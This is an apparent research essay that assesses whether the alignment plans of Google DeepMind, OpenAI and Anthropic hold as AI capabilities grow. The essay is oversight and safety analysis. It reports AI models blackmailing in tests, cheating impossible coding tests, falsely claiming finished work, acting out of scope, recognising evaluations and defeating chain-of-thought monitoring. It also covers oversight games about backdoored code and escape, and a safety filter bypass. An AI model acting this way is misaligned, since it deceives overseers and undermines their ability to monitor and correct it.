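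The UK AI Security Institute measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning. Astra's 50% time horizon, the length of problem it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be inflated because the model might have seen some of the problems in training. Even half that figure would be more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's.

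People disagree about the cause of the decline. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra is hard to monitor*, accepts that greater capability explains a large part of it, but would have expected that alone to produce a time horizon of only five to nine minutes. He suspects other causes too, and would prefer OpenAI to be at fault, because then it could fix the problem.

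Korbak's explanation is the more troubling for prosaic alignment because it requires no change of method. Later evidence partly supports it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) also found a strong correlation between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. Developers aim for better prediction in the first stage of training, so continuing the current paradigm can itself make chain-of-thought monitoring less reliable.

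Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated their lack of control as reassuring. The test asks a model to follow an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. About six months after the paper, OpenAI reported 60.9% for Astra, so the paper's reassurance no longer holds.

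The UK institute found that people can still generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it is more compressed than before and has more unclear phrases. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* suggests that heavy reinforcement learning may naturally push a model's writing away from ordinary English.

If models do more of their reasoning in vectors, researchers will need interpretability methods to read it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studies models that replace written steps with internal states. Its test adds a hint to a question and checks whether a monitor can tell that the model relied on it. Researchers can train a detector on the internal states or translate the states into text, but according to the paper, it is unclear whether either method recovers what written reasoning would have revealed. Pachocki hopes to combine such methods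 with monitoring of the reasoning that is still written out.

Other techniques held up better on the same model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Monitors given only its actions also did better than they had with Sol. But Mowshowitz points out that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's alignment comes from reading its chain of thought. As the chain of thought becomes less informative, it becomes harder to tell how well the training worked.

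### Learning during use

The Google DeepMind plan sets aside one way a model's behavior could depart from its training, which Shah and colleagues call goal drift. A model can learn from the material it is working with, without any change to its weights. If this learning were powerful enough, the model might revise its basic concepts during a long task, and goals based on the old concepts might change too. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues judged that this kind of learning was much too weak to cause goal drift.

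They gave three reasons. A 2020 forecast had predicted that AI would lag behind people at this kind of learning for a long time. The ARC-AGI benchmark, designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, tested the same skill. And developers had given up much of current architectures' capacity for long sequential reasoning in order to train them efficiently in parallel, which suggested that powerful enough reasoning might require significant architectural innovation.

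The architectural reason is weaker now. Looping adds sequential computation, and developers can increase the number of loops after training. Astra's design reportedly resembles one published by Geiping and colleagues. They rarely ran 64 loops while training their model, but found that it could use 64 effectively afterwards. Astra's use of looping is modest, so it has only begun to relax the architectural limit.

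Models have also become much more capable during use. Pachocki describes systems that carry out research projects, work together and are starting to advance science. To do this, a model must build on results that were not in its training data, although it doesn't have to replace its basic concepts.

None of this shows that a model's goals drift during a task. The clearest recent failures look more like goal misgeneralisation, in which a model behaves well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people. But they took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. The plan does aim to handle such failures.

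The 2025 judgement may still be correct about goals, but the reasons for it no longer justify leaving the problem for later. Shah and colleagues asked developers to keep measuring this kind of learning so that they would notice when the risk became plausible. A model that learned a great deal during a month-long project would still belong to the current paradigm, and developers could still train it. But the results of tests they ran before the project might no longer apply to the model by the end of it.

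## What gradual capability growth adds

Paradigm continuity lets developers apply an alignment technique to the next model, but it doesn't show how well the technique will work there. Capability continuity helps developers predict this. If the next model is only slightly more capable than the current one, tests on the current model are evidence about the next, and developers should discover mistakes while they can still correct them. This reasoning also relies on the seldom-stated assumption that a model's alignment changes only a little when its capability does.

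### One round of testing and correction

Kutasov and colleagues describe what Anthropic now does when it finds an alignment failure, and the blackmail case shows each stage. The company first looks for the cause. In the blackmail case, its researchers considered three possibilities: training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, the behaviour might have been a side effect of training for other abilities, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text.

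Experiments can then help distinguish between the possible causes. Misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, so the rewards were probably not the cause. The model also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about a different AI. The researchers concluded that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations, whereas the blackmail appeared when the model was acting as an agent, using tools to pursue a goal.

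Next, the researchers try fixes and check them on a test that differs from the new training examples. They apply the best fix to a full-scale training run and watch for unexpected effects. Then the company trains a stronger model, and the process starts again.

Capability continuity matters when developers move to the stronger model. If that model is only slightly more capable, the old fix is more likely to work. If the fix doesn't work, the failure appears in a system not much more dangerous than one the developers have already handled. Kutasov and colleagues think that models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, so Anthropic had time to discover the gap by testing. A developer who went from a chatbot to a vastly superhuman agent in one training run might have discovered the same gap too late.

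### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will rise "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data. They think they would very likely fail to foresee some major problem if AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete.

They draw two conclusions from the assumption. First, developers can test the safety approach as capabilities grow, and so detect flawed beliefs that show up only in stronger models. Second, the approach needs to cover only the AI that might plausibly arise over "the next several scales", meaning roughly the next few rounds of scaling up, and can leave more powerful systems for later.

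Planning only a few scales ahead saves a lot of work, but it requires good forecasts. Developers have to extrapolate trends and prepare for them, for example by strengthening the secure environments that models run in before any model can copy itself out. They also need to know what existing models can do. Shah and colleagues value releasing models step by step partly because users may discover an ability that the developer missed.

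The forecasts don't have to be perfect. Developers can meet an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, though this is too expensive to be a general strategy, and the less predictable capabilities are, the wider the safety margins have to be. Shah and colleagues can accept sudden improvements on three conditions:

- **Not too large.** A model doesn't go in one step from complete inability at a task to doing it reliably. The risks that most concern them involve complex plans, which an unreliable model would probably fail to carry out.
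- **Not too frequent.** Surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
- **Not too general.** The improvement is confined to a narrow skill, so the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do in the real world.

The conditions are loose. Shah and colleagues say a leap from chance accuracy to above 90% would be most worrying, but they don't say how many surprises a year would be too many. The condition about generality also seems too generous, because some narrow skills are dangerous largely on their own. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and expects agents to be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. A sudden gain in that skill alone could defeat many of the safeguards around a model.

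### Why acceleration is allowed

The assumption puts no limit on progress per year, because research done by AI counts as an input. This definition has a practical justification, since the AI systems that speed up capability research could also work on safety. Shah and colleagues point out that a leap in calendar time would look more like the usual trend if plotted against the amount of thinking that had gone into preparing for it. A true jump would arrive without a matching increase in the labour available to prepare.

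Suppose that every doubling of research effort requires 300 person-days of new safety work, and that a company has ten people to do it. They need 30 days, which is easy if effort doubles once a year. If it doubles every three days, they can supply only 30 person-days before the next doubling, so either AI has to do the other 270 or the company has to wait.

Filan raised this difficulty with Samuel Albanie, asking what would happen if milestones that needed new safeguards arrived every three days and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that AI would have to do much of the safety research. He described developers projecting a safety buffer, which is the amount of progress beyond the current model for which they think their tests and safeguards are adequate. As progress sped up, they would have to reassess the buffer more and more often. If they couldn't become confident enough about the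 next stage, they would have to stop.

Automating safety research is not the primary aim of Google DeepMind's plan, but Albanie said the plan would move closer to that aim if development accelerated. Capability continuity therefore makes acceleration manageable only if developers give enough of the new labour to safety, can trust the results, and are willing to halt when they can't.

### OpenAI's series of systems

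OpenAI came to a similar view. Its March 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company used to picture AGI arriving in a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI now regarded the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

If AGI will arrive abruptly, developers can only practise for it, by treating weak systems with far more caution than their capabilities seem to warrant. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it initially withheld for fear of malicious use. If AGI is one of a series of systems, developers make each system safe by learning from the one before, and releasing a model helps them learn. OpenAI thought disagreement over which to expect explained why some people in the field saw ChatGPT as a setback for safety and others saw it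 as a chance to learn.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) already described an iterative approach, in which researchers try to align highly capable systems and find out what works. Seeing AGI as part of a series of gradually more capable systems gives a reason to expect the lessons to apply to it. But OpenAI called insights from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

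OpenAI is less careful than Google DeepMind about specifying what growth is gradual relative to. It describes models as becoming steadily more useful "over the years", which measures growth against calendar time. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that AI is still on an exponential, and that people who respond only to the effects they can already observe will respond too late. His objection is stronger against OpenAI's account than against a plan that ties reassessments to inputs, though any plan needs to leave time to act on the results.

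By September 2026, Pachocki expected AI capabilities to jump at least as much in the next few years as they had in the previous three years. He attributed progress mainly to growing computation, so these may not be jumps relative to inputs. Still, he thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

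### A simple model of failure rates

A small amount of algebra shows what gradual growth contributes. Let c be a model's capability, and let f(c) be its failure rate, the share of situations in which it misbehaves after developers have applied some alignment technique. Suppose the failure rate changes by at most L for each unit of capability. If the next model is d units more capable, and developers apply the same technique to it, then

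f(c + d) ≤ f(c) + L · d

Suppose the current model fails 2% of the time. The table gives the highest failure rate the next model could have, for invented values of L and d.

| | Small step (d = 4) | Large step (d = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.5 percentage points | 4% | 32% |
| L = 20 percentage points | 82% | No useful limit |

The true rate could be much lower than these limits, and might even fall. But if L is large, developers can't infer much about the next model from the current one, even after a small step.

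Capability continuity is only about d. It means that a moderate increase in inputs won't produce a huge increase in capability, so developers can take small steps if they want to. It implies nothing about L, because behaviour could change abruptly even if capability rose exactly as predicted. For instance, a model might start to deceive its overseers as soon as it became good enough to get away with it. Paradigm continuity doesn't guarantee that L is small either, although similar training presumably makes similar behaviour more likely. A small L is therefore a third assumption, about carry-over, and small steps help only if it is true.

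Small steps also need correction between them. Fifteen steps of 4 units add up to 60, so if developers correct nothing along the way, the limit at L = 0.5 is again 32%. If they bring the failure rate back down to 2% after every step, no model in the series exceeds 4%.

Developers can correct only the failures they find. If m(c) is the failure rate that they measure, and e is the most by which their tests understate the true rate, the limit becomes

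f(c + d) ≤ m(c) + e + L · d

A model with a perfect test score could then still have a serious problem. With m = 0, e = 10 percentage points and L = 0.5, the next model after a small step might fail up to 12% of the time. Even smaller steps would reduce only the 2 points that come from the step.

### How well alignment training carries over

The evidence on L is mostly indirect. Anthropic's blackmail case suggests that L can be large when greater capability opens up a new use. According to Kutasov and colleagues, safety training based on conversations had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents. This could happen without a jump in capability, because the models only had to become good enough for a kind of work that the training hadn't covered.

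The same researchers measured how well fixes carried over from one kind of situation to another. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and showed the AI declining to act unethically. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. Examples in which a user asks for advice on a dilemma worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

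Training a model on scenarios too similar to the test can hide a problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it hardly ever used blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, so in the model above, m was close to zero but e was not.

Other training generalized further. Anthropic's constitution sets out how Claude should behave and why. Training a model on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

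These results concern new situations, while L is about new levels of capability. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. But Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on two of the company's smaller model classes, and they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

Even between situations, carry-over varied widely with the kind of training, and the researchers tried many versions of their training data to find what worked. If carry-over to more capable models is similar, developers can't take a small L for granted and have to achieve it with each technique.

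No one can calculate L in advance either. Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter systems work with higher-level concepts in settings less and less like their training. He thinks researchers have no satisfactory theory of it and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also warns that progress in alignment that generalises may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough.

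Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua begin to develop such a theory in *Alignment via Generalization* (2026). They describe what people want from a system as a large collection of specific requirements. A self-driving car, for example, has to stop at stop signs and avoid rare hazards. Developers train the system on some requirements, and the question is whether it also satisfies others in the collection.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough to estimate the difference between a system's score on the requirements it trained on and its score on the whole collection. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 freshly drawn requirements and 70,000 test examples to estimate this difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, on a scale where the worst possible score is 1. The guarantee covers one fixed system, so testers would need to evaluate its successor separately. They also note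 that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a training objective. This is a reason to expect failure rates to rise with capability if developers leave the objective unchanged.

### Oversight across a capability gap

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which one AI oversees another. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games against each other. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters defending opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

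The researchers used the results to give each model two Elo ratings, like those of chess players, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to show how ratings in each game rise with general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. They used these lines to predict how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

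| Game | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than the results for the other games, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally declines further as the gap widens.

The games differ in who benefits from greater ability. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped attackers more than inspectors, though mainly because stronger attackers wrote working backdoors more often rather than hiding them better. Developers may therefore be able to keep L low by choosing kinds of oversight that favour the overseer.

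Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the total gap is 400 points, n equal steps cover it, and a point of general ability adds a point of skill for both sides. If the overseer has an advantage of a points against an opponent of equal general ability, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

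[1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − a)/400))]^n

The table applies this formula to three invented advantages.

| Overseer's advantage over an equal | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

When the overseer has no advantage, dividing the capability gap into smaller steps makes oversight more likely to fail. Each step is easier, but not by enough to offset the extra chances to fail. With a large enough advantage, two steps work better than one, though four are slightly worse than two. Small gaps help here only if oversight already works well between near equals.

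The experiments are limited evidence because researchers prompted the models to deceive their opponents, the games were much simpler than real oversight, and each experiment covered only a single step. The formula treats the steps in a chain as independent, but real overseers might miss the same things as their predecessors. It also leaves out correction. Developers who noticed a failure could retrain the model and try again, but they would see no sign of failure if the overseer had been fooled.

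### When each AI generation helps align the next

Plans to automate alignment research depend especially heavily on small gaps. OpenAI's 2022 approach already aimed for an AI aligned well enough to help solve all the remaining alignment problems. *Alignment is not solved*, a post on the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike's blog, makes the optimistic case that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability could too, and that such a researcher is in sight. During 2025, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, went from a minor role to writing almost all of the research code.

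In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic also had Claude devise ways to correct alignment failures in another model, and judged them partly on evaluations that Claude never saw during its research. This guards against fixes that work only on familiar tests, but it doesn't show whether a fix would work on a more capable model.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the plan as a chain. Agent N works with human researchers on how to align its successor, Agent N+1, and together they estimate the probability that the successor is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, they deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The hope is that each gap is small enough for the current agent to do the additional research its successor requires. After a jump in capability, the best trusted researcher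 might be far too weak to study or supervise the new system, and there would be no intermediate agent to help.

Small gaps aren't enough, however. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no agent sabotages it. Alignment research involves many judgements that people can't check reliably, such as how much they can learn about a powerful model from an experiment on a weak, safe one. Estimating L is one such judgement. If people train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

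People may not think to look for some of the errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Current models also misreport their own work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished.

Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If the same blind spot causes all their errors, the chance is still 20%. A safety assessment that treated the studies as independent would be far too confident, even if the uncertainty reported in each study were correct.

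Smaller steps don't remove a shared blind spot, and each new agent may inherit it from the last. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think agents must learn to do these hard-to-check tasks reliably before people depend on them, since people might discover an error only after deploying a misaligned system. Albanie acknowledged to Filan that it is hard to use one aligned assistant to align its successor, and thought it highly plausible that the lack of a strong safety case would delay progress.

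## Sudden capability gains without new methods

A developer can train a language model with the usual methods and get one far stronger than anyone forecast. Researchers have argued about how often this happens since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. On some tasks, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, when their performance climbs well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples. Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

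If important abilities often appear suddenly, testing each model before training the next gives little warning of what the next one will be able to do.

### Whether the sudden gains are real

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the sudden gains came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has an answer ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent. Exact-match scoring gives credit only for a perfect answer, so the model's average score is

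p^10

If the scorer gives partial credit for each correct token, the average score is simply p.

| Score with partial credit | Score by exact match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Exact match would score a model at 50% and one at 70% both as failures, although the second is much better. Shah and colleagues report that most of the claimed sudden gains in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, were on tasks scored by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to scores that rise in proportion to the underlying probabilities, the trends became smoother and easier to predict.

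The choice of score doesn't explain every case. The 2025 survey lists several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, on which performance rose sharply even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers another explanation for these cases. Its experiments used toy models and partly reset language models, and varied only the random starting point of training. At the same scale, some runs learned a skill and others didn't. The jump within any one series of models was real, but the probability of learning the skill changed smoothly with scale.

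This matters to a company that can afford only one training run at each scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of learning a dangerous skill at one scale and a 40% chance at the next. The chance that the smaller model lacks the skill and the larger one has it is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. The company could easily be surprised even though the odds rose gradually and even if it had measured the smaller model perfectly.

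Shah and colleagues accept much of Schaeffer's explanation but doubt that it supports their own assumption of continuity. People usually care about the score that jumps abruptly, because a program with one wrong line may not run at all, and it isn't clear that anyone can predict that score from the smooth one. Shah and colleagues also suspect some hindsight, since researchers may identify the smooth score only after seeing the abrupt one jump.

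Their better evidence is that broad ability is easier to forecast than single skills. One study they cite predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points over a tenfold increase in computation, which takes roughly 20 months at the recent growth rate of about fourfold a year. Another study predicted the average error rate across 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. A third found that a common factor behind eight benchmarks, something like general competence, rose smoothly as computation increased by five orders of magnitude.

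An error of 20 points is still large if a company plans its safeguards around a threshold. If the company needs new safeguards at a score of 75% and forecasts 60% for its next model, the model could still reach that threshold.

Most of the reported leaps on single tasks were no larger than 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few in which a model went from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task researchers had chosen because language models tend to do badly on it. In both cases training compute had grown about tenfold or more, so models of intermediate size might have shown a more gradual rise.

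These studies generally keep the software around the model and the way people prompt it fixed. Shah and colleagues warn that a better prompting technique or set of tools could greatly improve a model at little cost. If outsiders discovered one that worked on a model already in public use, people everywhere would suddenly gain access to capabilities that had never been tested for safety, even though no developer had trained anything new.

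### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

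The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, so the organisations may have found more mainly because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that earlier AI tools had already scanned, and reported four that weren't real. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in judging which are real and serious.

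The seven-month lead is measured in calendar time, so it could come from a larger input. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Mythos was the first of a new group of models trained on next-generation chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after allowing for the model's greater size and the time that had passed, but he adds that the renewed ability to increase size is "effectively a trend break". On his account, capability continuity held, but capabilities rose faster than a forecast based on calendar time alone would have predicted.

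Google DeepMind's plan tolerates sudden gains that are not too large, frequent or general, and Mythos Preview seems to meet the condition on size. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in simulated attacks on computer networks. Epoch AI reports that in one simulation, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Models therefore went from never completing this attack to sometimes completing it, and Shah and colleagues mainly fear reliable success. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need reliability. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, chance of at least one success.

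In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI found continued improvement on single hacking challenges but significant improvement on attacks with many steps. These results also resemble the table of exact-match scores. A modest gain in the success rate of each step can produce a large gain over a long chain. If that is what happened, developers might have been able to forecast the result, but only by measuring the success rate of each step and knowing how many steps an attack takes.

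The gain was also fairly narrow. Claude Mythos 5, a modestly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, scored 36.7% on one benchmark of complete cyberattacks, against 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5, which uses the same base model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, beat Opus 4.8 by only 5.7% on a broad index of general ability, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Anthropic still considered the gain serious enough to withhold Mythos Preview from the public.

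Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could patch their software before others learned of the flaws. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it added filters that send risky requests to Opus 4.8. The filters were an existing technique and worked on the new model without a new theory of alignment.

The US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone got around Fable's filters by asking it to fix insecure code. In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic couldn't fix this, because a model that can repair a flaw must be able to recognise it. He also noted that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily find the flaws in the demonstration. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later returned, but the problem remains for any skill that is as useful for defence as for attack.

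### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI reported that month in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. In a September 2026 analysis of the index, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The five-point gap is therefore worth

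5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

of progress at the earlier rate. Part of that was due anyway. Astra had appeared by the end of September, at least 40 days earlier, and the trend predicts about 1.5 points in that time. This leaves an unexpected gain of at most 3.5 points, or three months, if Astra's score is the baseline. A rival also caught up quickly. On November 17, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* put OpenAI's newest model roughly level with Fable 5.2, which makes a discovery known only to Anthropic a less likely explanation.

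Progress looks faster over a longer period. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives Fable 5 a score of 161 on the same index. If the scores are comparable, Anthropic's Fable models gained 13 points in the five months from June to November, a gain that would have taken 11 months at the earlier rate. The best score from any company rose by less, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already ahead of Fable 5 in July.

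Acceleration might account for most of this. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, five months would bring

14 × 1.9 × 5/12 ≈ 11 points

against the 13 observed. This is only a rough check. It treats research as the only input that changed, and METR's estimate concerns an internal model somewhat different from the one Anthropic released. But it shows that 11 months' progress in five need not involve a jump.

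Some individual skills improved much more than the index. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%. A 37-point gain in one release is large, but it didn't take the model from inability to reliable success. Fable 5.2 also improved on robot tasks that Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do. Progress in other areas was uneven, and Fable 5.2 was still behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business workflows.

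In biology, the change looked gradual. Graders estimated that the work of teams using Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's next biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would. He expects some future model to be a step change, and isn't convinced that these tests will detect it in advance.

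Anthropic also decided that the model had not reached one of its thresholds for AI autonomy, but Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate leaves no room for confidence in that decision. A threshold that depends on judgement gives a developer less protection in a period of rapid progress, because people may still be arguing about whether one model has crossed it when the next arrives.

Anthropic followed its usual approach, releasing Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards and offering Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply through its cybersecurity and life-science programmes. Outside groups, including AISI and METR, tested the model before release. Anthropic says the model matched or beat recent models on most alignment measures. The company could still use its existing kinds of test on the new model, and the results didn't get worse as capability rose.

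### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's Gemini 4 Argon caught up with the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, though it seems like an enormous leap if one looks only at Google's models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it 53 points on a broad index, the score GPT-6 Astra already had. Argon gained 23 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's last model above its smaller Flash class, but Gemini 3.8 Flash had already made about half of that gain.

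Google DeepMind tracks Gemini's progress with its own index of 92 tests. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), the index rose by 0.118 points per month after April 1, 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Argon was above the trend, which the company attributes to more investment and computing power.

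If the company is right, Argon wasn't a jump by the definition in the company's safety plan, which measures progress against inputs. The index can't confirm this because it measures progress per month. Checking the explanation would require knowing how much the computation and investment had grown, and whether their past relationship to capability predicted Argon's score.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. iXBT reports that the finding relies on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, and that people still had to edit about 88% of code changes. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, by contrast, said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. Both claims could be true if Gemini's help is useful but modest. Research by Gemini would count as an input anyway, so Brin's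 account doesn't make Argon a jump either.

Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists four areas where Google wanted stronger safeguards before a wider release: misuse, instructions hidden in material the model reads, monitoring for misalignment, and the closed environments models run in. The safeguards in all four areas build on existing kinds of work.

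In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz's reading of the safety report gives a mixed picture of how well that work held up. Argon's written reasoning is readable by default, and it seems relatively aligned on ordinary measures. But it recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models. It can also often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though this makes it worse at hard tasks. In one case it rejected a piece of sabotage because the sabotage would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but that reason might not apply when nobody is studying the model.

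Mythos Preview, Argon and Fable 5.2 each beat some trend within a span of about seven months. None clearly beat the trend relative to inputs, but safety teams still had to deal with three surprises. Both companies responded by limiting access to their strongest version to selected users. If this becomes routine, it should require fewer resources than a series of emergency efforts, so developers may be able to tolerate more frequent surprises than the plan was designed for.

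### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI described a much more dangerous kind of sudden gain in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team will eventually train a system whose capabilities generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but whose alignment does not generalise with them. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

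Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that ate and mated, and gave them hunger and sexual desire. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but kept the desires and invented condoms. Humans soon outdid other animals on simple measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity, even though natural selection still worked the same way. They didn't need to redesign their own brains to do this, so Soares doesn't assume that AI will have to improve itself to make a similar leap.

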